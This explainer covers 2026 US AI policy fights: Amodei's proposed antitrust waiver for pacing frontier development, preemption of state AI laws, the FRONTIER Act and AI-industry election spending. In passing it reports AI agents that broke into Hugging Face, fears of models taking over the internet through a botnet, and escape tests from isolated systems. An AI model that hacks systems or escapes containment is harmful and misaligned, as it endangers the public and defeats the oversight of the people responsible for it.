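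The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this style of government "presidential regulation". Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the term to the June restrictions, which officials lifted within weeks after informal negotiations with the companies. Large companies can usually arrange a meeting at the White House, but a start-up with ten employees probably can't. In that respect, private negotiation is worse for small companies than a statute with a revenue threshold.

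The voluntary reviews have the same problem. Officials worked them out with the companies, and Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that many of the details were confidential. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called it a de facto licensing system. He could not tell which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. Carpenter and Moss would want to compare a rule's text with the public interest before calling it captured, but only the government and the people it chose to show this text could do that.

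## Why did enforcers from both parties resist an antitrust waiver for slowing AI down?

An antitrust waiver is legal permission for competitors to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his plan to slow AI development would require the US government to grant a narrow waiver. Within ten days, the Trump administration's two leading antitrust officials and their counterparts under President Biden all said that AI companies did not need special treatment or should not get it. Their reasons differed, and the cooperation they described as lawful is much more limited than a joint decision to delay training.

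### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed how a group of models can get out of control. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio complained, in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast, which is a fair criticism.

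By "pacing" he means that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders check the results, without halting training altogether. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
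2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The waiver is part of the second step. In his main text, Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote includes the phrase "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", as quoted in *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. He also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

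That wording is ambiguous, because companies could be allowed to discuss a slowdown and still break the law by agreeing to one. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, took Amodei to be asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By 7 October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown.

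Amodei called regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective way to pace AI development, because it would bind companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, he argued, so companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, relies much more on legislation. It proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, and the government could block training as well as release.

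The speed limit is the most specific proposal. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a new model could not help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its most advanced new models, with an exception for safety work.

### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

A joint slowdown would come under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the ban on agreements in restraint of trade that Madhavi Singh thought Project Glasswing might violate. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and agreements between competitors to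 limit output.

A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company would be promising its competitors to hold back both its research and its products. If a court treated that promise as a limit on output, the companies would lose the case however good their reasons were.

A safety defence might also fail under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous for their profession. A company that says the AI race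 is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would be unlikely to want to risk a lawsuit to find out, because successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and private parties and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials have decided not to.

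A company that slows down alone doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. Anthropic therefore didn't need a waiver to postpone training its next model from November to January.

### Sharing a vulnerability

If Anthropic found instructions that made several companies' models help attack a power grid, it could probably warn OpenAI and Google under existing antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

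The policy statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. It does not cover competitively sensitive information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. So Anthropic could send its competitors the dangerous instructions and a filter that blocks those instructions, but it would risk breaking antitrust law if it also told them it was holding back its next model until February and asked what they planned to do.

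### Agreeing on a test

Companies could also work together on a test of whether a model can escape from an isolated computer system. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research of this kind protection that Holland & Knight describes as partial. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the venture face only actual damages rather than triple damages.

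Companies that use the same safety test share a way of measuring danger, and each can still decide for itself whether to release a model that fails. If they promise each other that nobody will release such a model, the test becomes a joint limit on output.

A test can also exclude competitors. As AI Central observes, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Three large companies might agree on a test that takes more computing power than a smaller developer can afford. They could reduce this danger by publishing the test and letting outsiders help design it.

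### Agreeing to delay training

An agreement among three companies not to start training their next models before March would be the hardest case to defend and the closest to what Amodei meant by limits on the rate of progress.

Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company that finds a dangerous capability in its model stops work on that model and notifies other companies. They then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but high if the companies formally agree to pause. In another version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

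The terms that make a pause credible also make it easier to attack in court. Each company will want a firm commitment from the others, a way to check that they have stopped, and some penalty for cheating. Once these terms are in writing, a plaintiff can easily prove that the companies made an agreement.

### Four enforcers and their reasons

Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC, spoke about the issue at Georgetown University on 15 September. He said he was giving a personal view, and he did not name Anthropic. He was alarmed that companies were asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He called the combination "moat-digging" and thought the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

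Ferguson's argument is a plausible account of how a cartel could work, since the rules would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the companies inside stop competing. But it depends on the rules keeping newcomers out, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois exempt most small companies from their main duties. The argument fits a strict approval system much better.

Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, had replied to the proposal a day earlier. Ferguson complained about a request for regulation, whereas Khan argued that existing laws already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI companies were not exempt from them. Her argument is a good answer for a chatbot that harms a customer, but it is less clear how those laws apply to a model in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, were not on sale.

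Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. He added that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. That is a strong reply to companies that want to share information about vulnerabilities, but a weaker one to Amodei's worry that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken.

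Events that autumn gave Amodei's argument some support. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, was the most accommodating of the four. He thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety, and alluded to the 2014 statement as an example. He also offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

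Companies have some reason to want guidance. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI Central found no replacement by July 2026, although the agencies had asked for public comments. Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". He could want clearer rules for everyone and still oppose an exemption for AI companies.

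OpenAI also said that it needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks and that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, did not think antitrust law stood in the way. The talks appear to have been about cooperation on safety and not about a slowdown, so Lehane could be right that they were lawful, and Amodei could also be right that an agreement on pace would need something more.

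### The case for legal protection

Felstead, who works at the Center for Law & AI Risk, made the case for antitrust protection in June, before either of Amodei's essays. Anthropic had just said that it expected to slow down if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Each developer may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. No developer complied when the 2023 open letter called for all of them to pause for six months.

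He wants a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption, with conditions that stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks antitrust officials are right to distrust agreements between competitors, especially in an industry as concentrated as AI. The government can help in several ways that offer quite different amounts of protection.

| Form of help | Who provides it | What it does |
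|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or a policy statement | Justice Department and FTC | Explain what the agencies are likely to challenge; courts may find them persuasive |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Says whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Removes antitrust liability for the conduct it covers |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Makes each company obey a law, so that it needs no agreement with competitors |

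Agency guidelines and letters do not stop private lawsuits, and an agency cannot create a statutory exemption by reinterpreting the law, according to the analysis on Mondaq. If Amodei wanted firm protection for an agreement on the pace of AI development, he would need more than a supportive statement from the Justice Department.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to pause, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. In June, he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. Amodei's sequel moves toward this solution, since companies would not need to agree on a waiting period if the law imposed one on all of them.

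Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As Bloomberg described it, the bill covers shared warnings but not agreements to delay training. It would therefore protect the conduct that already carries the least legal risk. It could still be useful because a statute, unlike a policy statement, can protect companies from private lawsuits.

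Reports differed on how far the bill had got. Bloomberg said in mid-September, citing one unnamed person, that it was now part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) described only an attempt to add it in her headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Neither report shows that Congress has passed the exemption, and its place in the final defence bill is unconfirmed.

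### Competitors and commentators call it a cartel

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the waiver the day after Amodei proposed it, calling it the latest of several attempts by established Silicon Valley companies to shape AI regulation. If AI is as important as they say, he argued, "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write its rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome. But antitrust law exists to protect people in his position, and his argument about who should write the rules doesn't depend on his motives.

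Conservative writers objected to the regulation at least as much as to the waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have some good intentions but argues that costly rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". It also questions the evaluators' independence, saying that Anthropic has hired one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

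Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) made a similar attack on the sequel, and stressed that Anthropic's recent sale of shares to the public had made its insiders billions of dollars. Juliette Kayyem had asked Amodei to cancel the sale to prove he was serious, but the company went ahead with it in November. Eleven days after the listing, however, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, which was unlikely to please new shareholders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued in the meantime, so the delay will set Anthropic back somewhat less than six weeks.

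Il Foglio argues more precisely that Amodei wants to raise his rivals' costs. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators, which puts it at a disadvantage unless the government makes competitors accept them too. This explains why a company might ask for a rule that also binds itself. But a sincere company would ask for the same rule, because it would not want to be the only one paying for safety. And the rivals are mainly OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford a few evaluators.

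Some companies plainly lobby for fewer rules, as the campaign against California's SB 1047 showed. The newspaper is therefore less convincing when it cites the $5.3 billion that organisations reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025 as proof that companies can't be spending it to get fewer rules.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, also worried about the regulator. He called the sequel the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also feared that regulation would let companies with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and shut everyone else out.

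The objections from the left were more about self-regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doesn't think the industry should police itself. Karpf had also dismissed the investors' Little Tech agenda as self-serving, so he can't be accused of siding with the start-ups.

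Hanley and Rao (2026) were blunter in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". But their Washington Monthly article also gave advice on how to structure safety talks, so they did not want companies to stop talking altogether.

### One argument or several?

Kanter and Woodward served presidents of different parties, but both refused an exemption because, they said, antitrust law already permits real cooperation on safety. This is the clearest case of critics on both sides sharing an argument as well as a conclusion. Gomez and Karpf share a different argument, that the companies with the most to gain should not set the rules. Ferguson was similarly suspicious of the companies, but he also objected to the regulation they had asked for.

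The differences between these objections would matter if Congress passed Amodei's waiting period without a waiver. Companies wouldn't need a cartel to enforce the wait, so Kanter's objection would largely disappear, and Karpf would at least see a public authority in charge instead of the industry. The American Conservative would still expect the rules to crush new companies, and Ferguson could still complain about barriers to entry.

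If Congress granted the waiver without passing new rules, Ferguson's complaint about combining the two would be much weaker, because newcomers would face no new legal barrier. But the largest companies could then agree among themselves how fast to develop AI without taking on any legal duty to the public in return, so Kanter and Karpf would have more reason to object.

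## Where does the agreement between the two camps end?

The two camps disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Jonathan Kanter and Stanley Woodward could agree about the antitrust waiver because both were content with existing law, but on preemption, progressives want to keep the state laws and libertarians want to replace them. Both camps say they are preventing regulatory capture. Venture investors argue that only large companies can afford to follow fifty sets of rules, so Congress should write a single one. Progressives reply that the industry wants a single set so that it has only one legislature to influence.

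### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. At a House hearing that month, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued for the moratorium and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued against it. Andreessen Horowitz supported it, and OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws.

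The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among its opponents. Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his podcast, and Dario Amodei opposed it from inside the industry.

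The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican fell through. He has kept trying to override state laws. Hardly any senator would defend a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them, but many might accept a ban in exchange for federal rules.

### The White House goes around Congress

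In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a related theory, that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to eliminate state laws either.

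The administration got some of what it wanted when Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

In Utah the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, that would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its heaviest duties would have applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so concern for start-ups can't explain much of the opposition. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary, with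 69.5 percent of the vote.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to pair preemption with federal rules. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The legislators warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get courts to strike down other state measures.

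Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
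|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether the safeguards are adequate |

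The spending test spares nearly every start-up. A company like Safe Superintelligence would stay in the lowest tier as long as it had nothing to sell, no matter how much it spent.

The bill does not require approval before release, the kind of licensing David Sacks fears. But the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That ought to appeal to libertarians who disliked the improvised restrictions of June 2026.

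Progressives might worry more about the licensed assessors. Each of the largest developers would choose its own, and the bill's text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), protects assessors from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe happens anyway. Someone who was seriously injured could sue only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors evidently saw the danger of capture. Assessors would need to be free of conflicts of interest, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether they were really independent of the industry, though its reports couldn't make them independent.

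The preemption clause would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It targets the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was not satisfied, pointing out that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the system of private assessors would take years to set up. The bill's text supports this. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one was licensed. ARI also objected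 that the preemption would never expire, and feared that courts might apply it to laws that protect patients and consumers.

On 19 November, after the election, Trahan announced that she would turn the clause into "floor preemption", in which federal law overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. She had not yet released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico account that her new version also includes audits of AI that helps build its own successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may proceed without him.

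A federal floor would remove most of the progressive objection, but courts would have to decide which laws are stricter. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, the state's rule would clearly be stricter. It would be harder to compare an annual state audit that is fully public with a twice-yearly federal audit that is partly confidential.

### Stalled talks in the Senate, and a draft from Anthropic

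The Senate bill that Cruz and John Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar would have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It also included a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking those steps.

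*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the lame-duck session. In January he will have to negotiate from the minority. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on his committee has her own plan for catastrophic risks and that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers.

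Anthropic also wrote a draft bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a Politico report, says the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Officials would have to persuade a federal judge before they could suspend a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

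Anthropic, a frontier developer, wrote the text of a law that would govern it, and its draft limits the government's power more than the House bill does. This is unusually direct evidence for the authorship claim. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. But Congress had not adopted the draft, and companies routinely send drafts to legislators. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly proposing that the government be able to block training as well as release, which makes it harder to tell what Anthropic wants.

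Yeni Şafak also says the draft contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two conflict only if the federal law in the draft is weak. A progressive would also judge the company's sincerity by how strong that law is.

### Fifty sets of rules or one legislature

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued for a national standard in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his best example, online safety laws that require a company to verify its users' ages but restrict the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. He expects inconsistent rules to cost small businesses most, and thinks some services will withdraw from states where compliance is difficult.

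Compliance is a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a chatbot start-up with $4 million in revenue pays $40,000 to comply with each of twenty state laws. The total is $800,000, or 20 percent of its revenue. Complying with a single federal law for $40,000 would take 1 percent. A company with $4 billion in revenue could comply with all twenty state laws for 0.02 percent. The start-up can save money by designing one product for the strictest state, but this doesn't work if the laws conflict.

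The CCIA estimates a much larger benefit, with preemption saving the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

The FRONTIER Act would not help this start-up, which is a problem for the investors' argument. The Act overrides state frontier laws, whose main duties already don't apply to small companies, and leaves states free to regulate chatbots for children, hiring software and other uses of AI. It would mostly help OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. To spare start-ups fifty sets of rules, a law would also have to override consumer protection and civil rights laws, which is what the 203 state legislators feared.

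Progressives have a good point about the risk of relying on one legislature. A federal AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's largest political group, reminded campaigners after the election. If federal law displaced state laws and then went out of date, a company that liked the old rules would need the support of only 41 senators to keep them. Fiefia made a similar objection to the three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

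But fifty legislatures can also favour large companies, which can pay lobbyists in every capital when most campaign groups cannot. State results have been mixed. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. Colorado weakened its own law.

Fiefia and Butler both accept a federal role. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Preemption looks most like capture when Congress puts nothing in place of the state laws, as in 2025. A strong federal floor would be very hard to describe as capture.

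### What the campaign money bought

The same disagreement shaped the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Both work through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The main sources are Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article republished by NDTV Profit.

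| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, one national rulebook | Stricter regulation |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI ($25 million in 2026), the investor Ron Conway | Dario Amodei ($1 million) and other safety advocates; Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend them on elections |
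| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups also spent elsewhere, including on the race for governor of Florida.

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races partly because it picked easy ones. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway may gain a group access to them, but the group can't take credit for their election.

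The biggest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the industry did not gain an ally from its most expensive victory, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees protested after the race, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October, Conway said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

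Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (Bloomberg counts $4.1 million) supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's original AI law. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million opposing a Democrat and a Republican, and both lost.

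Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good, and that view probably influenced candidates more than the advertising did.

Each camp can find evidence for its version of capture in these figures. A libertarian can point out that Anthropic's chief executive paid to elect people who will write rules for his competitors. A progressive can point out that Andreessen Horowitz, which calls itself the champion of Little Tech, funds the same group as OpenAI's president. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the money shows intent on both sides. It has not yet moved federal policy much in either direction, though blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one.

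### Sanders and Bannon

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, so the libertarian camp will need Republicans to stop a safety bill, and it can't count on all of them. A second cross-party alliance, whose best-known members are Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, believes that AI is dangerous and wants strong limits on it. Sanders wants a law banning superintelligence. Bannon signed the 2025 statement that called for a ban, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

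So far the alliance consists mostly of people who hold similar views and sometimes sponsor the same bills. Josh Hawley has worked with two Democrats, Richard Blumenthal on the testing bill and Dick Durbin on a bill to let people sue AI developers over defective products. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Meta to ask how its LLaMA model had leaked. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes emerging support in both parties for bans on superintelligence and for mandatory "kill switches". In November a cross-party group in the House launched an AI safety caucus, though its members also want to keep America's lead in AI and may prefer much milder rules.

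The opponents of safety rules are also a bipartisan alliance. Leading the Future has a committee for each party, and one Democrat it supported, Jimmy Panetta of California, stresses innovation and competitiveness. Much like Sacks, these opponents argue that large companies get their way through safety laws, while Sanders, Bannon and Hawley argue that they do so through inaction. The lobbying for the 2025 moratorium fits Hawley's view better, but Anthropic's recent proposals at least partly fit Sacks's.

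The two camps also have different interests. Many leading opponents of the rules invest in AI companies. Sanders and Bannon have no venture fund to protect, but they have a stake too, because a politician or broadcaster can gain from public anger at technology companies.

The alliance is strongest when it wants to stop something, such as the moratorium or a data centre. Voters passed most of the restrictive data-centre measures in November, with counts of those passed ranging from about 33 to 43. Sanders and Bannon would find it much harder to agree on what to build. Sanders wants a new cabinet department to enforce his ban, while Bannon came to Washington in 2017 promising the "deconstruction of the administrative state". Sanders also wants a treaty with China, whose government Bannon has for years described as an enemy. Sanders would tie AI policy to union jobs and shared wealth, which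 few Republicans in Congress would vote for.

### Who wants what

People within each group disagree, and the table marks the main splits. Where it marks no split, it gives the position of the group's best-known members.

| | Progressive researchers and campaigners | Antimonopoly advocates | Libertarians | Venture investors | Populist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | **Split:** some want licences for powerful systems; AI Now prefers to ban particular uses | Wary of rules that large companies help to write; some would license large users of AI | Against | Against | **Split:** Hawley wants compulsory federal testing; Erick Erickson fears an approval process |
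| Liability | For, and against safety certificates that block lawsuits | For, perhaps including cloud companies | Leave it to existing law on fraud, injury and contracts | Punish people who misuse AI, not those who develop it | Hawley would let people sue developers |
| Audits | For independent testing, though AI Now trusts bans more | For, if public institutions set the rules | **Split:** Matthew Mittelsteadt accepts national transparency rules; Dickinson wants no new AI statutes | Doubt that safety plans prevent accidents; fear that small companies can't afford certificates | Distrust auditors who get money from AI investors |
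| State laws | **Split:** Public Knowledge accepts narrow preemption; EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state laws | Concentrate on federal remedies | **Split:** Thierer backed the moratorium; Dickinson prefers common law, which is mostly state law | Override them with one national rulebook | **Split:** Bannon fought the moratorium; the White House wants to override state laws |
| Open weights | **Split:** Mozilla sees independence from large companies; Meredith Whittaker doubts it | Lina Khan is in favour, but warns of companies that close their models later | For | For | **Split:** the White House would exempt cheaper open models from review; Hawley questioned Meta over LLaMA |
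| Data centres | Stop or slow construction | Separate cloud companies from model developers; build public computing | Remove barriers to building | Build more; give start-ups better access to computing power | **Split:** the White House wants more; many local voters want fewer |
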